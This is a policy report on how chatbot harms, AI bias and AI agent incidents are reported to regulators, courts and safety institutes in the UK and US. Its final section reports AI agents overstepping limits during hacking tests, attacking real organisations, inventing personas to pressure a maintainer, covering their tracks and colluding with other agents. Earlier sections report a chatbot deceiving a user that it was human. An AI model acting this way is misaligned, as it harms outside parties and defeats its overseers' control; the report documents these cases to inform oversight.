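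Carvão and the Harvard students Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) made the opposite case a month later in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*. They argued that the government was moving from reducing long-term risks towards speed and global competition. They accepted that security is easier to measure than safety, but thought security "potentially narrow" because safety implies a wider commitment to minimising harm.

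Some of their evidence is weak. They noted that OpenAI had asked the government in March 2025 to make the institute a single "front door" for companies, and they read CAISI's new mission as a sign that it was aligning itself with such firms. But the Biden White House had already made US AISI the "primary" point of contact for AI developers in October 2024. They also analysed 10,068 public comments on the Action Plan and found that nearly 94% of civil society respondents focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety. This shows that the government was out of step with the commenters, but it is little evidence of what changed at the institute.

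They were still right about priorities, as the comparison with NSM-25 best shows. Carson's description fits CAISI's methods, since CAISI kept the voluntary agreements, the testing and its role as contact point. But its list of subjects changed, and no longer includes autonomy, civil rights or the safety of individuals.

The institute's agreements with companies also shifted toward security. In 2024, US AISI agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI to study what NIST called "capabilities and safety risks". CAISI renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). When CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026, NIST announced the agreements under the title *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

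In November 2026, after the institute had changed its name again, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still listed Lutnick's six functions almost word for word, with "SI" (super intelligence, the administration's new term for all AI) in place of "AI". The list kept its focus on "demonstrable risks", and NIST had not added bias, chatbot users or a channel for incident reports.

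## 2025 and 2026: where reports of chatbot harm go

Reports of chatbot harm go to companies, courts, regulators and, from 2027, a suicide prevention office in California. They do not go to AISI or CAISI, and there is no sign that they did before 2025, so the security refocus probably did not divert any. AISI still studies how people use chatbots for emotional support, but no public body in either country seems to be responsible for collecting individual cases and working out why the model behaved as it did.

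### The lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

The best-documented cases have become public through lawsuits. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They alleged that the chatbot had encouraged him. OpenAI disputes this. According to their complaint, OpenAI's software had flagged 377 messages in his conversations for self-harm content. His parents found the conversations on his phone after he died.

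A Florida mother, Megan Garcia, had brought a similar case in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son. She sued Character Technologies, whose app Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. According to the Pulitzer Center, seven more families sued OpenAI in November 2025, alleging that its chatbots lacked adequate safeguards and had contributed to severe mental health crises and suicides. MLex (2026) reported at least 20 wrongful death cases against AI companies in the United States by June 2026.

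A lawsuit can reveal far more than a complaint form, because a court can order a company to hand over chat logs and internal documents. But lawsuits are slow and usually require a severe injury, a family that finds the conversations, and a lawyer willing to take the case. If a friend talks a teenager out of following a chatbot's advice, nobody is likely to sue. A settlement can also end a case before the evidence becomes public.

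The evidence may also change hands. *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Character.AI was in bankruptcy and its users' chats were up for sale. The Consumer Federation of America warned the judge that advertising technology firms and data brokers could exploit the chats, which are also some of the best evidence of how companion chatbots treat vulnerable people.

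Michigan Public (2026) reported that the Human Line, a support group for people affected by chatbot harm, had grown from a few people chatting on Reddit to about 200 members by January 2026. Some members had been through a crisis themselves, and others were friends or relatives of people who had. One founder, Etienne Brisson, had found very little help after a relative became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and spent three weeks in hospital involuntarily.

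### How many people are affected?

The largest figures come from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so that is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI also found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, as the Pulitzer Center notes.

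These figures suggest how often people in crisis talk to ChatGPT, but not how often ChatGPT makes a crisis worse. Many of these users would have had the same thoughts without it, and it may have helped some of them. OpenAI also chose what counted as a sign of crisis, and outsiders cannot check its count against the conversations. The estimates cover only ChatGPT, and OpenAI has since said that they "may significantly change as we learn more".

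Surveys give a better idea of how many people could be exposed. Nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a November 2026 briefing from GAO, the office that audits the US government for Congress. GAO warned that general-purpose chatbots tend to flatter users and reinforce their views.

It also noted that the Food and Drug Administration had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot without presenting it as a medical product probably has no legal duty to report to the agency's MedWatch database, even if millions of people use the chatbot as a therapist.

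### The Federal Trade Commission

The main federal recipient of these reports is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers. Anyone can file a complaint, and the FTC stores complaints in Consumer Sentinel, a database it shares with law enforcement. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* found about 200 complaints there against major AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. That is far fewer than OpenAI's 1.2 million, but the two numbers measure different things, and most people probably never think to report a conversation to the FTC.

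Many of the 200 complaints were about usage limits or unhelpful customer service, but some described psychological harm. One person wrote that OpenAI's sudden removal of its GPT-4o model had left them shaking and unable to eat, and that their psychiatrist had adjusted their medication. Another, who had talked to ChatGPT after a son's funeral, said the chatbot had confessed to making a joke about sexually assaulting a child. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* drew on a separate batch of complaints to the FTC, including some from ChatGPT users struggling with mental illness.

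Such complaints can alert the FTC to a problem, but they are weak evidence of its cause. FedScoop could not verify them. The grieving parent kept screenshots but deleted all the conversations, so an analyst might never learn what led to the remark. The FTC does not respond to each complaint. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency uses complaints to decide where to investigate and to warn the public about trends in fraud.

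The FTC can also demand information from companies. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they measure, test and monitor the effects of their chatbots on children and teenagers. Its questions included how the companies look for harm before and after releasing a product. It issued the orders under its power to conduct wide-ranging studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose.

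This inquiry had not produced a report by June 2026. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex that companies were cooperating, that data was arriving and that he expected to publish "sometime next year", meaning 2027. Such studies usually take about five years, so that would be faster than most. He hoped the findings would help legislators, who were relying mostly on anecdotes and high-profile cases. He said he did not "want to learn about the market through enforcement" and wanted to understand the industry before suing anyone.

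Ferguson's approach makes sense for a regulator that does not yet know what normal practice is. It also means that the FTC's main source on chatbot harm is seven companies' answers about their own procedures, focused on children. In February 2026, Senators Scott and Gillibrand asked the FTC to look at older people as well. *Letter to FTC re AI Chatbots* (Scott and Gillibrand, 2026) gives the example of a Mr Wongbandue, who had been forced into early retirement by a stroke. An AI companion repeatedly assured him that it was a real person and gave him a fake address where they could meet.

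In September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the FTC then demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. It is unclear how much of this concerns conversations with chatbots. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) discussed the news alongside a different problem, AI agents that had exceeded their instructions and hacked outside websites.

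### State attorneys general and California's reporting law

State attorneys general, who enforce consumer law in their states, have been less patient. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, brought a wide-ranging civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. In December 2025, dozens of attorneys general had asked the big AI companies to treat mental health incidents like cybersecurity incidents, with clear procedures for reporting them. That was only a request, and one of its main aims was to have companies notify affected users.

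More than 35 US states had introduced or passed restrictions on companion chatbots by June 2026, and at least seven had passed rules on how chatbots interact with minors, according to MLex. But a rule against sexual conversations with children does not by itself require a company to report violations to the state.

California does require reports, under SB 243, which the governor signed on 13 October 2025. The law applies to chatbots that can meet a user's "social needs" and sustain a relationship over several conversations, but not to customer service bots, most video game characters or simple voice assistants. ChatGPT may well count even though it is not mainly a companion, because it remembers users and many people confide in it.

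Under the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), operators must have a protocol to stop their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From 1 July 2027, they must also report every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. Each report must give the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describe the company's protocols. It may not contain anything else, and the law specifically rules out personal information about users. The office will publish data from the reports.

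This protects privacy, but the total is a strange measure of harm. It rises when a chatbot detects that someone is in danger and refers them to a hotline, but not when it misses the signs and encourages the person instead. A high total could mean that many users are in distress, that the software is good at detecting distress, or that it refers too many people who don't need help. Companies must measure suicidal thoughts with "evidence-based methods", which may reduce unnecessary referrals, but the office will not see any of the conversations.

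The law lets people harmed by a violation sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Detailed evidence about failures will therefore probably still come out in court.

| Channel | Who reports | What they report | Recipient | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC complaints | Anyone | Whatever they choose to describe | FTC, which shares it with law enforcement | Already open |
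| FTC chatbot study | Seven companies | How they test for, monitor and limit harm, especially to children | FTC | Ordered in September 2025 |
| SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots in California | Yearly number of crisis referrals, plus protocols | California's Office of Suicide Prevention | 1 July 2027 |
| Ofcom complaints | Anyone in the UK | Problems with an online service | Ofcom | Already open |

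Other states may go further. Virginia's legislature asked its technology commission, JCOTS, to study two chatbot bills in 2026. JCOTS's *Supplementary Report* (2026) includes among its principles requiring transparency from companies to "build the evidence base" and allow independent oversight. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warned that a patchwork of laws would make compliance harder without protecting children much. She also favoured transparency, and safeguards aimed at "documented harms". Such safeguards require someone to document the harms first, and fifty states using different reporting forms would do that badly.

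### Ofcom and the gap in the Online Safety Act

In the UK, the responsible regulator is Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act requires online services to assess the risks they pose, deal with illegal content and protect children from harmful material. These duties do not include notifying Ofcom when a user comes to harm. Members of the public can complain to Ofcom, but it does not rule on individual complaints. Like the FTC, it uses them to see where problems are growing.

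Parliament wrote the Act mainly for social media and search engines, so whether it covers a chatbot depends on how the product works. In November 2025 Narayan told the House of Commons that it covered chatbots involving "live search and user-to-user engagement". A chatbot that searches the web could therefore fall under the Act, as could an app where people share the characters they create. A companion app with no search function, where users talk only to a bot, might not, even though it could do as much harm.

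In the same exchange, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson said that some of the most acute harms occurred in one-to-one conversations. Onwurah's committee had heard conflicting evidence from ministers and Ofcom on whether the Act covered generative AI at all, according to Westminster Brief. Narayan replied that the government had commissioned work on any gaps.

The government then took about three months to promise a change in the law. In December, Narayan asked members of Parliament to point out gaps in the Act, Hersey reported in *UK minister asks lawmakers to point out Online Safety Act's gaps* (2025). On 10 February 2026, he said in a written answer that officials were still reviewing how the Act covered chatbots. Later that month, the prime minister announced that the government would close the loophole and make all chatbot providers comply with the Act's duties on illegal content. Influence's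 *February AI policy update* (2026) described the plan in March, when the government had not yet changed the law.

Those duties would help in the worst cases, since encouraging suicide is a crime in the UK. They would do less about emotional dependence or delusions, because it is not illegal for a chatbot to agree with everything a lonely person says. Companies would also have to deal with illegal content but not report what happened to users, so Ofcom would supervise more companies without necessarily learning of more cases.

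### What AISI still studies

AISI's role in this is research. In the February 2026 answer, Narayan said that it works closely with developers to understand risks and find ways to reduce them, and that companies were using its findings to strengthen their safeguards. He did not suggest that it would look into particular cases.

AISI's best-known finding on the subject comes from its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025. AISI asked a representative sample of just over 2,000 people in the UK whether they used AI for emotional support or social interaction. A third had done so in the previous year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. If the daily figure holds for all UK adults, roughly two million of them use AI this way every day.

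AISI also looked at posts in a large Reddit community for users of AI companions. When the service went down, some users described what they called withdrawal symptoms, including anxiety and poor sleep. This is probably the closest AISI has come to observing chatbot harm outside a laboratory, though the evidence depends on what people choose to post.

The human influence team has continued to run experiments since then. In April 2026 it published a study showing that how users phrase their messages affects how sycophantic a model is. In June it released RealityTest, which the AI Security Institute says checks, in text and speech across five languages, whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. The chatbot that told Mr Wongbandue it was a real person failed to do this.

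This work is useful, but it can't replace a system for reporting incidents. Surveys are bad at finding rare, serious harms. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a survey of 2,000 people would most likely find none of them. People who have died or are in hospital don't answer surveys, and respondents rarely supply the conversation or the model version.

An experiment supplies both, but AISI cannot ethically run one that leaves a suicidal teenager alone with a faulty chatbot for months. The worst known cases occurred in long, private conversations with vulnerable people, and those conditions are among the hardest to recreate.

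Incident reports show what went wrong in individual cases, but not how many people had similar conversations and were fine. A survey can help estimate that number. AISI has survey evidence, but the incident reports are scattered among companies, courts and regulators.

### Following one case through both systems

Adam Raine's case shows that the analysis would have to happen at the chatbot's developer. OpenAI had the first evidence, because its software flagged his messages while he was alive. It has since offered parents alerts about their teenagers' conversations, but outside researchers found in October 2026 that ChatGPT was slow to send them (Klein, 2026, *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes*). Even a prompt alert would go to the family, so it would not inform a public body that the safeguards had failed.

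After his death, his parents went to court, where each side can hire experts to examine the logs. But the experts' job is to help the court decide who was responsible, and other companies may learn little from their work. His parents could also have complained to the FTC, which might have used the complaint to choose what to investigate.

OpenAI said in its defence that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. If California's SB 243 had applied, many of those messages could have counted as crisis referrals in the new reports it requires, and the state would have received a number that made the safeguard look effective.

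CAISI could in principle have tested the same model, because its predecessor's agreement with OpenAI provided for access after release. But nobody had to send CAISI the case, which is far from its focus on national security. The October 2026 US guidance on reporting would not have changed this, since it concerns agents that breach their operators' limits.

If Adam had lived in England, a coroner would have investigated his death. When a coroner investigates a child's death, the Online Safety Act lets Ofcom demand information from regulated services about how the child used them. Ofcom could probably have used this power on OpenAI because ChatGPT can search the web, but might not have been able to use it on a simpler companion app.

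A coroner who sees a risk of further deaths must also write to whoever could prevent them, and the recipient has 56 days to reply. The letter is the closest thing in either country to an incident report with a public recipient, and better than a count of referrals because it explains what happened to a particular person. But a coroner has no laboratory to test language models, and the process begins only after someone has died.

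AISI has the technical means to study a case like this. It regularly tests OpenAI's models, and its research on sycophancy is directly relevant. But coroners and Ofcom have no duty to send it the conversations, and it has no power to demand them from the company. Unless somebody chose to involve AISI, OpenAI's own engineers would do the technical analysis, as they would in California.

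## 2025 and 2026: where reports of bias go

When Peter Kyle took bias out of AISI's remit in February 2025, he said his department was dealing with it through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. Neither gives people a way to report that an AI system has discriminated against someone. The Challenge was a small grant competition that ended the following month, and the assurance work supports companies that check AI systems for customers. People in the UK and the US who suspect an algorithm has discriminated have to go to a regulator or a court, as they did before 2025, though the US government has weakened its own channels. Neither country has made anybody responsible for noticing when complaints about several organisations involve the same model.

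### The two programmes Kyle named

The Challenge was still running when Kyle described it as current work in his letter of 24 February 2025, but it ended within five weeks. DSIT launched it in 2023 and spent just over £465,000 on four projects, according to the department's account of the results, *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025). The findings mention no second round.

One project tested language models for bias in hiring. Coefficient Systems, a technology company, gave the models sets of CVs that were identical except for the applicant's name and asked which candidate was best qualified. It repeated this 200 times per job for each model. The models showed racial and gender bias, but not always in the same direction. One tended to prefer women for a job in human resources and men for a job as a senior software engineer, so an employer who checked the model on one vacancy could miss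 its bias on another.

King's College London studied a model that predicts cardiac arrest in hospital patients and found that it worked less well for people with short medical records, including younger patients and emergency admissions. The Open University found varying amounts of gender and disability bias in its own software for predicting how students will do. DSIT concluded that all four projects had detected some bias, which somewhat overstates the Alan Turing Institute's result. The institute tested a model that classifies the tone of financial news and found inconsistent performance but no significant gap between texts about the Global North and the Global South.

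This research was useful and resembled the career-advice experiment that AISI ran in 2023. But the researchers chose which systems to study, and nobody could report a case to them.

The assurance work continues. AI assurance means measuring whether a system is trustworthy and telling others the result, for example through a bias audit. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the British market and announced an £11 million innovation fund. It also promised a consortium to turn assurance into a profession. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads the consortium, which has an initial term of one year. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists the consortium's tasks, which include a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information that assurers need, but not taking complaints.

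An assurance firm could well discover that a hiring tool is biased before the tool rejects anyone, but the firm would normally report this to its client. The client may also not let the firm look closely. DSIT acknowledged that companies sometimes withhold information from assurers to protect commercial secrets. The fund may not help much with ordinary hiring software. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) describes the fund's focus as "highly capable AI systems" and says the fund will work alongside AISI's research on security risks.

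### Who can take a complaint in the UK

The main public bodies are the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces the Equality Act in Great Britain, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law. Both gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February 2026.

Mary-Ann Stephenson, chair of the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), said the commission can examine the data a system is based on if it identifies potentially discriminatory outcomes, but the commission is short of money. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights transcript *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), the government has kept the commission's budget at £17.1 million since 2012, which Stephenson described as a 35% cut over ten years.

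She gave the example of an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because the app's facial recognition, which was worse at recognising black faces, did not recognise him. It was hard for him to find a remedy outside court, and he could not have afforded to go to court without the EHRC's support. The EHRC's budget is frozen, so it can support few people in this way.

The ICO can act wherever an AI system processes personal data, which covers nearly all decisions about individuals. It is also gaining the power to make a company pay for an outside expert's technical report on its system. William Malcolm, one of the ICO's directors, told the committee that this would let it look "under the hood" for bias. Neither regulator can block a product before release.

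Sector regulators cover some of the rest. Ofcom, for instance, can act on discriminatory content online if it is criminal or falls within the Online Safety Act's rules on protecting children. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reported that at least 13 UK regulators had some responsibility for AI and that none was dedicated to it. Stephenson thought healthcare was well regulated and social security less so.

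All these bodies rely partly on people noticing that something went wrong, but people often can't tell when bias has affected them. Stephenson cited a November 2025 Home Office report on the facial recognition algorithm used with the police national database. The algorithm wrongly reported a match for black women in up to 9.9% of cases. A black woman who was wrongly matched might complain about the mistake, but she would have no way of knowing that it happened more often to people like her unless someone had tested the algorithm.

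### What the minister told the committee

Narayan told the same committee three weeks later that existing law already applied (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). An organisation is just as responsible for a discriminatory decision made with AI as for one made with an older statistical method. Regulators mostly check compliance after release, and people who suffer harm can go to court or, if the problem concerns their data, to the ICO.

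Narayan was less sure how well this worked. Onwurah asked whether the government had completed the analysis of gaps in AI regulation that an earlier committee had requested in 2023. Narayan said he had "not seen a single look" at where the gaps were, though the government had found and acted on a gap in online safety. Lord Murray asked how anyone monitored the safeguards for automated decisions, such as the right to contest one. Narayan said this was outside his "realm of understanding" and offered to reply in writing.

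Narayan also said that AISI made up for the lack of prior approval by assessing models before release and helping developers reduce the risks. This doesn't work for bias, which is outside AISI's remit.

Murray brought up an algorithm that the Department for Work and Pensions had used to look for benefit fraud, and that turned out in 2024 to produce discriminatory outcomes. He said the government had learned of this because campaign groups challenged it. The warning therefore seems to have come from outside government, even though the government ran the system. Narayan could not remember whether the system counted as AI, and said departments had to properly enforce the standards in their contracts.

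### What changed in the United States

In the United States, discrimination complaints go to the agency that covers the activity. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) handles employment, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development handles housing. Their duties come from civil-rights laws that apply whether or not a decision involved software, and the renaming of US AISI did not affect those duties.

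An order about civil-rights enforcement probably did more to reduce the government's attention to AI bias than anything Lutnick told CAISI. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, in which a rule that looks neutral hurts one group more than another, regardless of intent. Much algorithmic bias works this way, since a model can learn to give older people lower scores without anybody wanting it to. The Associated Press reported that September that the EEOC was closing its pending disparate-impact complaints, though workers could still sue on their own.

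The administration kept using the word "bias", but mostly to mean political bias. NIST's agreement with the institute's research partners, which dropped "AI fairness", also asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias", Wired reported in March 2025. On 23 July, the day the AI Action Plan came out, Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order covers government purchases, so it did not change the law for private employers. But federal officials now had a clearer policy to cite when reporting a chatbot for bias if it seemed too left-wing than if it gave women worse advice.

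States can fill some of the gap, and Colorado came close to requiring companies to report algorithmic discrimination to its attorney general. Under the state's 2024 AI Act, a developer that learned its system had probably discriminated would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every known customer using the system.

Colorado's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination never took effect. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which drops it, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). From 1 January 2027, companies must instead meet requirements on transparency, disclosure and record-keeping. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* adds that only the attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. For employers, the law also involves human review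 and reconsideration of decisions, as Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers* explains. This may help a rejected applicant get a second look, but the employer would not have to report the result to the state.

Even these weaker rules may start late. Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged the Colorado law in court, and in mid-2026 the legal news site LawFuel reported that enforcement was paused for both that law and its replacement. The pause lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, and xAI does not have to file that request until the state finishes writing its detailed rules.

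### One hiring tool, five employers

Suppose five employers screen CVs with the same software, which has learned to mark down people who graduated before 1990. The employers didn't ask for this and don't know about it. A 58-year-old woman applies to all five, and they all quickly reject her.

In the UK, she would first have to find out that software was involved. Employers must tell people about decisions that are solely automated, but if a recruiter glanced at the ranking before rejecting her, the employer might argue that a person had decided. If she found out, she could bring an age discrimination claim against each employer in an employment tribunal. She could also complain to the ICO about the use of her data and ask the EHRC for help.

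The ICO has perhaps the best chance of tracing the rejections to one model, because it can investigate the software company as well as the employers. In November 2024 it published the results of its audits of companies that make AI recruitment tools, with almost 300 recommendations. But it would need a reason to investigate this company, such as several complaints that named the same product. Coefficient's method would not have caught the problem without changes, because it varied only the names on the CVs, and names are a poor guide to age.

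In the United States, the same applicant could file a complaint against each employer with the EEOC or a state agency. The EEOC could match the five complaints, but it has little reason to look for unintended bias, which it no longer prioritises. New York City requires employers to publish yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, but the audits cover sex, race and ethnicity, not age.

A similar case has already reached court. Derek Mobley, a man over 40, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used software from Workday and got none of them. He was the first to suspect a common cause, because he had been rejected often enough to see a pattern. He sued Workday instead of the employers. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed his age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action, which other rejected applicants aged 40 and over could join. Workday denies that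 its software discriminates.

| Recipient | What it would receive | Could it trace the rejections to one model? |
|---|---|---|
| Employment tribunal (UK) | A claim against each employer | Only if the evidence in a case led back to the software |
| ICO (UK) | A complaint about use of her data | Yes, if it chose to investigate the software company |
| EHRC (UK) | A request for support | Possibly, but it can take few cases |
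| EEOC (US) | A complaint against each employer | In theory, but unintended bias is a low priority |
| Federal court (US) | A lawsuit, possibly against the software company | Yes, if applicants suspect a common cause and can afford to sue |
| Colorado's attorney general (from 2027) | A complaint that an employer broke the new rules | Unlikely, since companies need not report discrimination |

The software company is not in the table, although it may hold the results from all five employers. Colorado's 2024 Act would have required it to tell the state and the other employers once it discovered the problem. Neither the Act's replacement nor the British arrangements Narayan described requires this.

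### Specialist regulators or a single one?

The British government argues that discrimination depends on how people use a system, so the regulators who know each use should handle it. Narayan wrote in February 2026 that regulation should apply "at the point of use" for the great majority of AI systems. Stephenson's evidence partly supports him. She pointed out that police in London had used live facial recognition more in areas with larger ethnic minority populations, a policing decision that no test of the algorithm would reveal. She also said that the government should first give existing regulators enough money, including enough for them to work together.

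Critics reply that specialists cannot regulate problems they don't know about. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' September 2026 report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, called the law "patchy and confused" and said that powerful developers were too free to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Colorado's replacement law is stricter on this point, because neither side can use a contract to shift responsibility for discrimination claims, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute went further than the committee, telling its members that the UK has no regulator at all for employment and recruitment, as Computer Weekly reported. That overlooks the EHRC and the ICO, though neither specialises in hiring.

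The critics are right that regulators lack access before release, but only partly right about what happens afterwards, because the EHRC can demand data and the ICO will be able to demand technical reports. The harder problem is knowing when to use those powers. AISI could help, since it has the technical staff and already tests the large models that some hiring tools may rely on. Kyle's wording would not stop it from helping the EHRC with a case. But its agreements are with the developers of those models, and it might have no access to the finished hiring product.

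In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted a single AI regulator to act as a central contact point for concerns and to monitor harms. Such a body could receive all five of the applicant's complaints and notice that they concerned the same software. The government's reply was due by 14 November. Campaigners told the prime minister in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) that the government had missed this deadline.

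## Summer 2026: AI agents act beyond their instructions and no reporting duty clearly applies

Misalignment incidents stayed in AISI's remit when ministers removed bias from it, but nobody had to report them to AISI. In summer 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outside organisations during tests of the agents' hacking skills, though nobody had told them to attack real targets. No law clearly required the companies to report this. AISI saw one of the incidents first-hand because it happened during AISI's own tests.

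### Parliament asks how AISI would find out

Earlier that year, members of Parliament had twice raised the question of how AISI would learn about AI failures outside its own laboratory. On 5 February 2026, a House of Commons committee was examining the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which makes providers of essential services report more kinds of cyber incident to their regulators. Iqbal Mohamed MP had proposed several amendments about AI (transcript in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*, 2026). They would have added new kinds of failure involving machine-learning systems to the reporting rules, including failures whose effects someone had limited or prevented, which would have covered some near-misses.

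Another of Mohamed's amendments would have given AISI a legal source of incident reports. It would have required the government's cyber incident response team to share the relevant technical information with AISI within 72 hours of receiving a report that materially involved a machine-learning system.

Ben Spencer, the opposition's technology spokesman, presented the amendments without having discussed them with Mohamed. He thought they were meant to gather data on AI's role in cyberattacks, and he spoke mainly about criminals and hostile states using AI. As a result, the committee barely discussed cases in which an AI system fails or oversteps its instructions with no attacker involved, though the amendments' wording fits those cases at least as well.

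Narayan, the junior technology minister, replied that the bill did not single out any source of risk and that naming AI would give it "undue priority". He said the government was already dealing with AI risks at the point of use and through AISI. Spencer withdrew the amendments.

Narayan's argument is stronger against some amendments than others. A special rule for AI failures would have treated them differently from problems such as floods or faulty software. But the 72-hour rule applied to reports that the government would already have received, so it would have placed no extra burden on the companies. Narayan also cited AISI's work as a reason not to change the bill, but Mohamed had wanted to give AISI better evidence for that work.

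On 27 March, Narayan answered a written question from 18 March about what mechanisms AISI had for receiving "systematic information" about incidents involving autonomous systems in critical national infrastructure. He said that AISI worked closely with leading AI developers, which "enables information-sharing to mitigate risks". He added that AISI's tests had found many vulnerabilities, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed before release, and that AISI shared what it learned with government departments. He did not mention any channel through which departments, infrastructure operators or anyone else reported incidents to AISI.

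In a second answer that day, Narayan said that under the bill a provider would have to tell its regulator about any serious enough incident, whatever the cause, including failures of machine-learning systems. For example, if an AI agent at an electricity company shut down part of the network by mistake, the company might have to tell the energy regulator, but AISI would hear about it only if somebody decided to pass the report on.

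### AISI discovers an incident in its own tests

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. The transfers came from a test in which AI agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff had run the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

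In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It invented several people to pressure one of the project's maintainers to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it left behind.

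AISI found no resulting harm in the real world. It was not very reassured, because several cases came close to causing harm and avoiding it had depended on people being careful.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The share of runs with such actions is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves, because most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent, and some agents reused what others had left, so the runs were not independent.

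AISI's choices also made the behaviour more likely. Staff had deliberately given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions made the challenge seem impossible to solve without going beyond the task. But agents sometimes went beyond the task even when they had everything they needed. AISI could not tell how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

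AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It briefed the NCSC and other authorities the same day, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives 4 August as the date AISI published its findings. AISI also told GitHub, where much of the activity took place, and began arranging an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

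AISI then changed how it runs such tests:

- Staff now have to justify giving agents internet access, and AISI is building tighter controls on what they can reach.
- AISI is introducing monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a test. Its general security monitoring had caught the July incident three days after the behaviour began.
- Staff are to assume that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and to limit in advance what it could do. They will also check that the intended solution works.

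The incident originated at AISI, which also discovered it. AISI needed no reporting channel because its own staff had logs of everything the agents had done. Like the companies, it could also choose how much to publish about its own mistakes. The incident gave AISI excellent evidence about how OpenAI's and Anthropic's models behaved on AISI's computers, but could not show what the same models were doing at those companies.

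### The Hugging Face breach

Earlier in July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the break-in on its own. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. It did not yet know whose agent it was. OpenAI identified itself as the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

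OpenAI had been testing how good its models were at hacking, with some safeguards switched off. Unlike AISI, it had meant to keep the agents off the internet. They gained access on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, looking for material that would help them pass the test. OpenAI's technical report says the company noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board that the agents had improvised, and that 700 joined the attack.

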